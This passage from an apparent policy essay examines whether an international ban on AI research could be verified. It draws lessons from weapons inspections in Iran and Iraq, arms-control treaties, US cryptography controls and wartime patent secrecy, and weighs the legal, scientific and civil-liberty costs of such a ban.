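The IAEA's technical managers also wanted Iran to declare, as a baseline, any past work or equipment that Section T now prohibited. Blanc doubted the value of this, because Iran would almost certainly have submitted an incomplete and misleading declaration. The managers wanted an agreed list of technical specifications for suspicious equipment as well. Blanc thought such a list could do harm by implicitly permitting Iran to work just below the thresholds, and he preferred to investigate case by case. Inspectors of AI research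 would face the same choice between precise rules, which people can work around, and vague rules, whose meaning people can dispute.

Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017), a commentary by a supporter of the deal, concedes that inspections under Section T would happen only after evidence of cheating. It argues that the breadth of the ban helps, because inspectors with evidence of unapproved work would not have to prove what Iran intended. This argument is convincing for detonation systems, though even those have civilian uses, such as oil exploration.

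It is less convincing for computer models. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024), in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, searched several hundred recent Iranian academic papers and examined 157 that discussed relevant technology. They conclude that Iran was probably violating the ban on modeling under academic cover. But much of the software in these papers also has ordinary uses. One program came from Los Alamos, and many Western universities use it for civilian work. Gorwitz and colleagues, who are longstanding critics of Iran, read the papers in light of its past deceptions. A reader without that suspicion might see the normal work of a nuclear engineering department. They also write that nobody implemented Section T seriously, and that some of its designers believed it was unverifiable.

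### What became of Section T

Section T was tested only briefly, because the deal took effect in January 2016 and the United States left it in May 2018. According to Schiff, Iran disputed that Section T gave inspectors authority to visit weapons-related sites and refused access to military bases, although Blanc reports that it had occasionally let inspectors into military sites. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA had relied on for most of the checking.

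Three years later, foreign intelligence services detected research that inspectors no longer could. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that around March 2024 the United States and Israel learned that Iranian scientists were doing computer modeling and metallurgical research that could be useful for a weapon. This is good evidence that spies can sometimes detect research that happens largely on computers. But they could not establish the purpose of the modeling. Some American and Israeli officials thought it was a worrying sign, while others on both sides called it a "blip". The United States privately warned Iran, and Iran's explanations eased some of the concern.

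The Iran nuclear deal expired on October 18, 2025, as Oelofse (2025) reported in *Iran says it's no longer bound by nuclear deal limits*. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main nuclear sites that June, and Iran had not let inspectors into them since, Murphy (2026) reported on November 19 in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

Experts disagree about whether a new deal should try again to verify that Iran is not working on a nuclear weapon. Ruhe (2026), in *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran*, wants inspectors to have clear and enforceable authority to check this, which he says the 2015 deal lacked. *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks*, published by the Arms Control Association in April 2026, calls such verification desirable but would leave it for later talks, because it is technically and politically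 harder than accounting for uranium. As an alternative to monitoring, it suggests a process for investigating accusations.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

Iraq had to accept far more than Iran did, because it had just lost a war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The order also covered research and development facilities. The Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to enforce this, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), by UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, lists the inspectors' rights. They could go anywhere without notice, interview people, copy any record, and take samples out of the country for analysis, all at Iraq's expense.

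Even so, the inspectors needed years to learn what Iraq had done before the war. In 1991 Iraq declared that its work on VX, a nerve agent, had been laboratory research. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), UNSCOM had evidence by 1995 of work on a much larger scale, and in 1996 Iraq admitted producing 3.9 metric tons. Inspectors uncovered the biological program partly through purchase records. Iraq had imported tens of tons of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used.

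Documents were just as important. In September 1991 inspectors found papers on Iraq's bomb program in a Baghdad building and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi soldiers kept the inspectors in the parking lot for four days. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then turned over more than half a million pages, which it said he had hidden on a chicken farm. According to a 1999 United Nations report, UNSCOM had sent the Security Council favorable conclusions that it had generally reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value, and it had to revise them because of new material.

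The inspectors' monitoring system seems to have worked once it was in place. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that Iraq tried to hide some forbidden missile projects in 1992 and 1993, stopped them when monitoring became fully operational, and resumed forbidden missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Kamel and other senior Iraqis said in interviews that inspections had deterred them. UNMOVIC was judging its own work and that of its predecessor, but what American investigators found after the 2003 invasion mostly supports its account.

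The inspectors had less success with knowledge that a single person could hide. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge program, buried blueprints and sample parts in his garden in the early 1990s. They stayed there through every inspection until he handed them to the Americans in 2003. In January of that year, inspectors did find about 2,000 pages at another scientist's home, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers, but the IAEA concluded that they were his personal files and described work it already knew about. An AI researcher could store that many pages on a memory card.

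### The false conclusion of 2003

UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of many of Iraq's chemical weapons. But Iraq had secretly destroyed other chemical and biological weapons in 1991, along with records of them, and could not then prove that nothing was left. After Kamel's defection, inspectors increasingly expected Iraq to show that it had nothing left, which UNMOVIC calls "a mission impossible" in many cases.

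According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA reported in February 1999 that it saw no sign of meaningful amounts of weapon-usable material in Iraq, but could not be absolutely certain because such material can be hidden. The American government went further in October 2002, when the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* attributed years of obstruction to Iraq's determination to keep "a sizeable remnant" of its arsenal, along with equipment and expertise.

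Inspectors returned in November 2002. They wanted to talk to scientists without Iraqi officials present, but most of the scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder. By March 7, 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted its terms. The IAEA told the Security Council the same day that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later. American investigators then searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons program.

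The inspections had largely disarmed Iraq but had not convinced the governments that mattered most. Iraq's earlier lies were part of the reason, since any gap in the records looked like more concealment. An AI ban could produce the same problem even if nobody lied. A company that deletes its forbidden code to comply with the law cannot prove that it kept no copy, so it would do better to let inspectors delete the code.

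UNMOVIC draws two other lessons that bear on MIRI's draft. A mandate should be as specific as possible, because both sides will exploit loose wording. This is close to the opposite of Blanc's advice on Section T. An inspectorate must also be independent and look independent. Governments supplied and paid most of UNSCOM's staff, and Iraq accused the staff of spying for the United States. MIRI's draft would have American and Chinese agencies verify each other's compliance directly. That may be the only arrangement the two governments would trust, but each would have good reason to see the other's inspectors as spies.

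### Two weapons conventions

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, states promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Its central article does not mention research, and vaccine research often requires the same dangerous microbes as weapons work. The convention also has no inspection system.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. Its biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Western governments were suspicious but did not understand the scale of the program until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one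 of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

MIRI's drafters expect a determined intelligence community to notice most large AI projects. Biopreparat is a counterexample, since it had far more staff than all the leading AI companies combined and still kept most of its secrets for about fifteen years. It operated in a closed society, without inspectors and before commercial satellites, so an AI project might be harder to hide. But Biopreparat also needed fermenters, test animals and an island for open-air tests, and most AI research needs nothing so conspicuous.

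Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of companies and defense laboratories. Opponents of inspections in AI laboratories could make the same argument.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a large inspectorate, and by 2023 its inspectors had watched member states destroy more than 70,000 metric tons of declared chemical weapons. But the convention mostly leaves small-scale research alone. A laboratory can make up to 100 grams a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring it. The drafters could allow this because an army needs tons of a chemical to fight with it. MIRI's allowance of sixteen unmonitored chips follows similar reasoning, but sixteen chips are enough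 for a good deal of useful algorithmic research.

To detect hidden work, the convention relies on challenge inspections, which no member has ever used, according to Scher. Britain had an obvious occasion to demand one in 2018, when it accused Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, only months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons Russia had declared. It did not. A government that demands an inspection would have to reveal some of what it knows, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some violators, but nobody can tell how well it would work.

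### Why the test ban leaves design alone

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids only nuclear explosions. States can still design new weapons, simulate them on supercomputers, and do experiments with plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction. India objected during the negotiations that this would let the established nuclear powers keep improving their arsenals.

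Verification is a major reason for the narrow scope. An explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive gas, and a worldwide network of sensors monitors for both. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. No sensor can detect a simulation. The United States also wanted to keep running simulations so it could maintain its weapons without testing them.

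A ban on explosions still restricts research indirectly. Few governments would rely on an advanced warhead that nobody has tested, which limits how much designers can achieve with computers alone. Newcomers are more limited because they lack data like that from the more than a thousand past tests behind American simulations. They could still build a simple first bomb, however. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima without having tested the design.

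The treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The network can also miss very small explosions. American officials have accused Russia of conducting explosions too small for it to detect, which Russia denies.

An AI treaty designed the same way would ban large training runs but not research. It would hold research back less than the test ban does, because AI researchers can try most ideas on small models.

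### Paying scientists to do something else

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would work for countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It gave scientists grants for civilian projects and paid them directly. Roughly 70,000 people took part over two decades. Russia withdrew in 2015, and the center now operates from Kazakhstan.

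The best evidence on whether such grants work comes from a survey that the political scientist Deborah Yarsike Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber published in 2005. They questioned 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, and about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less willing. But the survey measured only what scientists said they would do, and those who won grants may already have differed from the others.

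The center provided only weak verification. Its funders could audit the projects they paid for, but in 2001 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, noted that most senior weapons scientists worked on these projects only part-time and that the State Department did not monitor the rest of their work. A scientist could therefore work on weapons while receiving a Western grant.

A similar program for AI would be affordable. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies $500,000 a year (a salary assumed for illustration) would cost $2.5 billion, a small fraction of what investors now spend on AI. The program would mainly reduce the number of people a secret project could hire. It would also have to deal with remote work, because an AI researcher can help a foreign project without leaving home.

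### How much carries over to software

In these cases, inspectors and spies mostly discovered hidden work through materials, documents or people who talked. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to Iraq's growth medium, but a small research project needs few of them. Documents may be more promising, because AI researchers keep detailed logs of their code and experiments, probably better ones than Iraq's weapons scientists kept. However, researchers can encrypt or delete these logs in seconds. Defectors should be about as useful as before, as long as the project still needs people.

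Software also has one advantage for inspectors that nuclear physics lacks. The Americans and Israelis who learned of Iran's modeling in 2024 could not tell what it was for, because the same calculations can serve a reactor or a bomb. An inspector who obtains a new training method can measure how much compute it saves, and under the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty the code's purpose would not matter.

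A missed violation of an AI research ban would probably do more harm, though. If Iran had simulated a bomb undetected, it would still have needed enriched uranium, which inspectors were monitoring separately. Section T was therefore a backup, whereas a limit on chips depends on the research ban to stay effective.

A ban on AI research might also have to last much longer than any past inspections of weapons research. MIRI's drafters think a halt could take decades. The longest period of intrusive checks on a country's weapons research, in Iraq, lasted about seven and a half years. It ended in December 1998, when the inspectors left ahead of American and British bombing.

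## What would the checking cost in liberty and science?

An AI ban would apply mostly to people in countries at peace, whereas Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war. In many of those peaceful countries, people could challenge the ban in court. In the United States they would have a good chance of winning, at least against rules on what they may publish.

### What American courts would ask

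The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts treat an order that stops speech in advance, called a prior restraint, as worse than punishment afterwards, partly because the public never learns what the censor removed. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat classifying AI research as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional.

Whether the First Amendment limits an AI law depends largely on which part of an AI system the law covers. Mark and Scher doubt that the amendment protects a model's parameters, which instruct a machine and don't express one person's ideas to another. But a research ban mainly covers algorithms, and the amendment probably does protect training algorithms, because engineers write them as readable text, argue about them, and learn them in graduate courses. A court might protect a company's research less than a university's.

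The usual test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but Mark and Scher treat these words as the standard the government would have to meet.

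Suppose the government wants to suppress a paper on an optimizer that saves 15% of training compute. It could argue that human extinction is irreparable, but the rest of the test would be much harder to meet. The harm would not be direct, because somebody would still have to combine the optimizer with other methods, find the chips and train a dangerous model. Nor would it be immediate, since those steps would probably take years. The government would also have to show that the harm would "surely" result, which is hard to do when arguing from a 10% chance of extinction, as Scher and colleagues do. The judge who stopped *The Progressive* from printing its article knew that hydrogen bombs worked, but nobody can show a court a comparable AI catastrophe. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative danger, even an existential one.

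The government would have a better case against a paper that explained how to train a catastrophically dangerous system on a home computer. But a research ban has to stop the earlier papers that lead up to that one.

Mark and Scher think licenses for training and releasing models would do better in court than limits on research. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that prevented a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, and did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Courts may therefore accept a future danger as a reason for narrower rules. A licensing scheme that affects speech needs safeguards, such as clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court. So MIRI's plan has a firmer legal basis for limiting training runs than for limiting research.

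Congress could try to forbid the experiments and leave publication alone. The Supreme Court has never recognized a right to run experiments, and governments already prohibit some research on biological and chemical weapons. A ban on experiments alone would probably be easier to defend, but it would leave a large gap, because people could publish untested ideas and proofs and a hidden project could test them. MIRI's November draft closes the gap by forbidding governments to allow the publication or teaching of prohibited research, and those are the provisions an American court would be most likely to strike down. Signing a treaty would not protect them, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

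Inspections raise legal problems too. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it required a warrant if an owner refuses to let inspectors in. It also allowed the president to turn down an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives governments no such right. Congress could easily write the same limits into a law implementing an AI treaty.

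### Europe and China

European law protects scientific research more explicitly than American law does, but also makes it easier to limit. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that research shall be free of constraint, then permits limits that are necessary and proportionate. Germany's constitution protects research and gives parliament no general power to restrict it, so any restriction must protect another constitutional value, such as human life. Even so, German law punishes certain research on human embryos with up to three years in prison.

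A European court would weigh the danger against the loss of freedom, while an American court would start by presuming a prior restraint invalid. A credible forecast of catastrophe might be enough to justify a narrow ban. A ban on every small gain in efficiency, like the one in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, would be harder to defend as proportionate.

China's constitution also mentions the freedom to do scientific research, but says that citizens may not use their freedoms to harm the interests of the state. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law, and the state secrets law already covers science and technology. A ban would therefore meet little legal resistance in China. But American officials would worry that the Chinese government could exempt its own laboratories, since no Chinese judge could hold it to the ban. Chinese officials would worry that an American judge might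 release American companies from it.

### The fight over cryptography

The closest American precedent for controlling algorithms is the government's attempt to control cryptography, the science of secret writing. Governments dominated the field until university researchers began to invent strong codes in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that other countries would adopt codes it could not break.

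In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers at its upcoming symposium might violate arms export law. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but some graduate students let their faculty advisers present their papers so that their universities would stand behind them, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*.

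The next spring the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret. It relied on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. Davida faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone except federal agents how the device worked. The order included no reason, duration or instructions for appeal. Officials withdrew it within months, after protests.

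The NSA also sought a law to limit the publication of cryptography research but could not get one through Congress, according to The Encryption Compendium, an online history of the subject. It then turned to voluntary review. A study group that included academics and the NSA's general counsel considered making the review compulsory but rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. Under the plan the group adopted, authors could send the NSA a paper when they submitted it to a journal, and were free to ignore the agency's advice.

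By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, both of which it settled with the authors. The burden looks small, but not everyone accepted the compromise. Davida, who sat on the study group, dissented because he thought voluntary review could lead to compulsory review. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that advisers to the National Science Foundation called the plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's mission.

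Voluntary review would be much harder to run for AI than it was for cryptography. Wallerstein explains that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, mostly colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. A single large AI conference now accepts thousands. Even in cryptography, the NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper might get past it, and that kind of paper would most endanger an AI ban.

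### *Bernstein* and the end of the controls

Export rules were more coercive than voluntary review. The U.S. government treated encryption as a munition and required a license to export technical information about it. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials applied these rules even to talks at open scientific meetings inside the country, because foreigners might hear them.

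Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department said he needed one for the program, for instructions in plain English and for his academic paper, though it dropped its claim to the paper after he sued. Under later Commerce Department rules, people could print encryption code in a book without a license but needed one to put the same code on a floppy disk or the internet. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, unless they referred it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not ask a court to review the decision.

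In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled two to one that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority noted evidence that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves. The dissenting judge saw code mainly as a tool, because most people who want encryption software want to encrypt messages, not read the program. Courts would have to settle the same argument about a training algorithm, which is both a scientific idea and a tool for building a model.

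The *Bernstein* ruling is weaker support for AI researchers than it looks. In September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place because the government rewrote its rules. But in 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. That court also allowed judges to consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

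The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000. The lawsuits were one reason, but probably not the main one. Foreign companies already sold strong encryption, so the controls made American software firms lose business without keeping the technology from anyone. Online shopping needed encryption to protect credit card numbers. More than half of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to loosen the rules.

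Commercial pressure would also work against an AI research ban, and far more money is at stake than there was with encryption. But the United States controlled encryption largely by itself, so foreign competitors gained the business its companies lost. An agreement that included China would remove much of this disadvantage. If governments believed the warnings about AI, they would also be trying to prevent something much worse than a loss of intelligence-gathering.

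### What wartime secrecy did to invention

None of this measures how much science the controls on cryptography prevented. The best numbers on compulsory secrecy come from the economist Daniel Gross's research on the Second World War.

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. It issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications, on subjects as different as radar and synthetic materials. A recommendation from any one of four agencies was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift one. Officials canceled nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945. This let Gross compare inventions kept secret for different lengths of time, and companies that received many orders with companies that received few.

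Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that companies with many secrecy orders moved their patenting out of the affected fields, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some temporarily stopped patenting altogether. Later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for a long time, apparently because a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes its figure from an earlier version of the research, which compared those patents with secret patents filed in 1940. Many of the 1940 patents stayed hidden for years longer.

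The secrecy also worked. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in print until after the war.

Preventing follow-on inventions would be the purpose of an AI research ban, so the more worrying result is that companies moved out of whole fields, even though the government had ordered them only to keep particular inventions secret. Large companies suffered less than small ones. If AI followed the same pattern, small companies and perhaps universities would give up more permitted research near the boundary of the ban than a company like Google, which could pay for lawyers and withstand the delays.

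### What suspicion did to scientists

The China Initiative shows what can happen when a government investigates researchers without banning their research. The Justice Department started it in 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it in 2022. Many of the academics it investigated were of Chinese origin. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

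*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million scientific papers to trace researchers' moves, and found that a steadily increasing number of Chinese-origin scientists were leaving the United States for China. The team also surveyed more than 1,300 academics at American universities. Over a third of the Chinese-origin scientists felt unwelcome and nearly three-quarters felt unsafe, with the most fear in engineering, computer science and the life sciences (Zhuang, *US-based scientists of Chinese origin still feel 'chilling effects'*). People who were already worried may have been more likely to answer, so the survey could overstate the fear. The affiliation data don't have that problem, but they can't show why each person left.

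Another research team, which includes the political scientist Margaret Roberts, studied what happened after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating foreign ties in 2018. According to Technology Times, the team tracked the publications of over 102,000 scientists from 2015 to 2020, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* shows that citations of the first group's work dropped sharply relative to the second's. An equal decline in both groups would probably have had a cause other than suspicion of China. Some scientists whom nobody had investigated changed their research topics because they felt they had to choose between American grants and Chinese partners. The team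 also found tentative evidence that the most affected fields had advanced more slowly in both countries than in the rest of the world.

As tensions between the United States and China grew, the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8–11%. If an AI ban had the same effect on 30,000 researchers whose work remained legal, the loss would equal the work of 2,400 to 3,300 researchers. The effect could be smaller, because inspectors under a treaty would follow published rules and check everyone, or larger, because the ban would make some research a crime.

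The burden would probably fall most heavily on researchers born in China, who include many of the leading AI researchers in the United States. American officials would mostly be looking for people who might help a secret Chinese project. If officials treated birthplace as a warning sign, some of those researchers would move to China, where American inspectors would have more trouble tracking them.

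### Watching people and reading their secrets

Scher and colleagues want to verify the research restrictions with non-invasive measures such as interviews and whistleblower programs. Governments that want more certainty would need more intrusive checks. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that the surveillance needed for high confidence that nobody is secretly improving algorithms "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than checks on chips. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes this argument even though he supports slowing AI development when safety requires it.

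MIRI answers that leaving research alone would eventually require even more surveillance, because governments would have to monitor ordinary computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and are sure it is undesirable. They would rather watch tens of thousands of researchers now than everyone with a computer later. This is a good argument if the ban works. If research continued in secret at even a tenth of its former pace, governments would watch the researchers and still face pressure to watch everyone else some years later.

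The checking would also expose trade and state secrets. Carlsmith compares an AI regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can read an aircraft maker's confidential designs because it does not build aircraft. Rival states have no obviously neutral body to do this. Americans would assume that anything they showed international inspectors would reach Beijing, and Chinese officials would assume that anything they showed would reach Washington.

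A complete halt would reduce this problem because companies would have fewer new methods to reveal. The problem would return when governments wanted to end the halt, because developers might have to explain how they had built a new system to prove that it was safe. The leading country would have the most to lose from such disclosures.

### Safety research and the price of delay

Exempting safety research would not be enough to protect it if researchers were afraid to rely on the exemption. An interpretability researcher who can't tell whether a study is legal would be safer studying something else. Prison terms would make switching topics more attractive, as would a penalty like the "corporate death penalty" that Sanders and Casar propose for companies that violate their ban on AI systems.

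Carlsmith thinks a halt could probably hold for a few years but perhaps not for decades, because algorithmic research is hard to police. He therefore wants researchers to spend the time on alignment work with real AI systems, including work that AI does itself. MIRI's drafters expect the alignment problem to take much longer to solve, and they worry more than he does that research on advanced systems will produce dangerous capabilities. If Carlsmith is right about how long a halt can last, a rule that discouraged safety research would waste much of the time the halt was meant to provide.

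ITIF (2026) opposes the Sanders–Casar bill mainly because of the benefits that would be lost. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that better AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He says the benefits of AI are "already tangible", while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". MIRI's plan would let people keep using existing models, so future benefits are a stronger argument against it than current ones. Some of those future benefits might need more capable general-purpose AI, though nobody can say how many.

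A simple model illustrates the harm that delaying superintelligence might do. Carlsmith notes that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths. Each year of delay then adds about 0.75 percentage points to the average living person's chance of dying before it arrives. For people alive today, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of dying from unsafe superintelligence by roughly 0.75 percentage points a year. For humanity's long-term survival, the relevant danger of delay is that something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, causes an existential catastrophe in the meantime. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year for this risk.

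Suppose also, using two invented numbers, that building superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of extinction and that safety research during a halt halves this risk every ten years. In the first year the risk falls by about 1.3 percentage points, which easily justifies the delay. But the yearly improvement shrinks as the risk does. After about nine years it drops below 0.75 points, and people thinking only of those now alive should end the halt. People who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival should continue it for about 38 years.

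The model's assumptions favor opponents of a halt, since no technology is likely to prevent every death. But a halt lasting decades is much easier to justify if future generations count for a lot. Safety research also has to continue during the halt. If chilling effects slowed it so much that the risk halved only every thirty years, the risk would fall by less than 0.5 points in the first year, and even the start of the halt would not be worthwhile for people alive today.

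### Who would hold the power

Castro also argues that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage, because China would keep developing advanced AI. This is a serious objection to the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would bind American developers whether or not China stopped. It has less force against an agreement that binds both countries. But Carlsmith warns that even then, a halt could give an authoritarian country time to catch up, or access to algorithms through the inspections. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

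Other critics fear their own governments more. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued against licensing and surveillance of AI models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), before anyone had drafted a detailed research ban. He predicted that such controls would concentrate power and could undo some of the social progress made since the Enlightenment. The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that controlling the world's computing power risks creating a permanent authoritarian society, especially while democracies are weakening.

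A research ban would add to the powers that worry these critics. Officials would have a list of the most capable AI researchers and where they work, legal grounds to question them, and the authority to decide which mathematics people may publish. They could often refuse to explain a decision, because an explanation might reveal a forbidden method. Software that scans a laboratory's messages for signs of illegal research could also scan them for criticism of the government.

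This kind of power can affect people who are never arrested. The Ninth Circuit's opinion quotes a 1996 finding that software companies had "considerable incentive" to keep quiet about their dissatisfaction with export policy, because they needed licenses from the same officials. Those officials controlled only exports, whereas officials enforcing an AI research ban could decide whether a company's research was legal at all.

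MIRI's drafters reply that the present course would concentrate power far more. Scher and colleagues argue that if somebody built a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They could gain overwhelming economic and military power and perhaps keep it permanently. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), another MIRI paper, lists this concentration of power among the risks that a halt would address. The drafters add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear publications, so the agreement would partly be an extension of existing powers.

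This reply is in some tension with MIRI's main argument. MIRI's researchers think nobody is on track to make a superintelligence obey anyone. If they are right, the present course would usually end in extinction, not dictatorship, and the case for a ban should rest on that. The reply about power works best for people who are more optimistic than MIRI about alignment. They have reason to worry about the company or government that succeeds first, and some might support a halt for that reason alone.

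The reply also compares the agreement only with unrestricted development. A government could instead limit chips and large training runs and leave research mostly free. That would postpone the same concentration of power for at least a few years while intruding less on people's work and private lives. The research restrictions are worth their added danger only if they make the halt last much longer.

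Scher and colleagues propose multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. The *Bernstein* ruling suggests that researchers would also need a firm deadline for each decision, quick access to a judge, and a rule that the government must prove its case. Transparency would be the hardest safeguard to provide, since both officials and companies would want to keep the forbidden methods secret.

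Governments also tend to keep emergency powers. The Patent Office's authority to impose secrecy began as a preparation for war, and a 1942 law limited it to the duration of the war. But the authority stayed in force until the national emergency formally ended in 1952, and by then Congress had passed the Invention Secrecy Act to make it permanent. Officials imposed only 1,171 secrecy orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. Legislators could make an AI research ban expire unless they voted to renew it, but companies and governments would then have a reason to prepare before each vote for the race to start again.

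## Could a ban hold without policing research?

Most of these drawbacks come from watching researchers. Governments could avoid them if they could stop AI from advancing by limiting something else, such as chips, finished models, publications or money. They could also settle for a ban that lasts only a few years.

### Lowering the compute limit every year

A coalition could offset better algorithms by lowering its compute limits as fast as the algorithms improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, it would cut each limit to a third of its previous level every year. Inspectors would keep counting chips and operations, and nobody would have to judge research papers.

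The ceiling on monitored training runs could fall for a long time without affecting most people, because few organizations train at that scale. The allowance for unmonitored chips is harder to lower. In MIRI's November draft, it starts at sixteen H100s. If it were cut threefold each year, it would reach a single H100 in two and a half years and a high-end gaming card in four. Officials would then have to register gaming computers or stop lowering the limit.

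If they stopped there, the limit would still protect against some things for a while. A gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed can do about 6 × 10²¹ operations in a year. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The card would need about 16,000 years to do 10²⁶ operations, so its owner would need methods about 16,000 times as efficient to match such a run within a year.

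| Yearly gain in efficiency | Allowance falls from sixteen H100s to one gaming card | One card can match a 10²⁶ run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.3 years | 14 years |
| 3× | 4 years | 9 years |
| 6× | 2.4 years | 5 years |

The times in the last column don't account for the card's small memory and are based on the assumption that every gain works at small scale, so the real times could be much longer. Superintelligence would presumably also take more computing power than a 2026 Claude model did. But if AI has doubled the pace of research, the times would be shorter.

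Lowering the legal limit over time would do less about hidden clusters. Outsiders can mostly find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100s, but a lower limit wouldn't help them find smaller ones. As algorithms improved, a hidden cluster of a given size would become more useful every year.

Officials would also have to know how fast methods were improving. If each year they cut the limits threefold while the best methods improved fourfold, the limits would be about four times too loose after five years. Secret research could cause this error, because officials would see only the methods that people published or declared.

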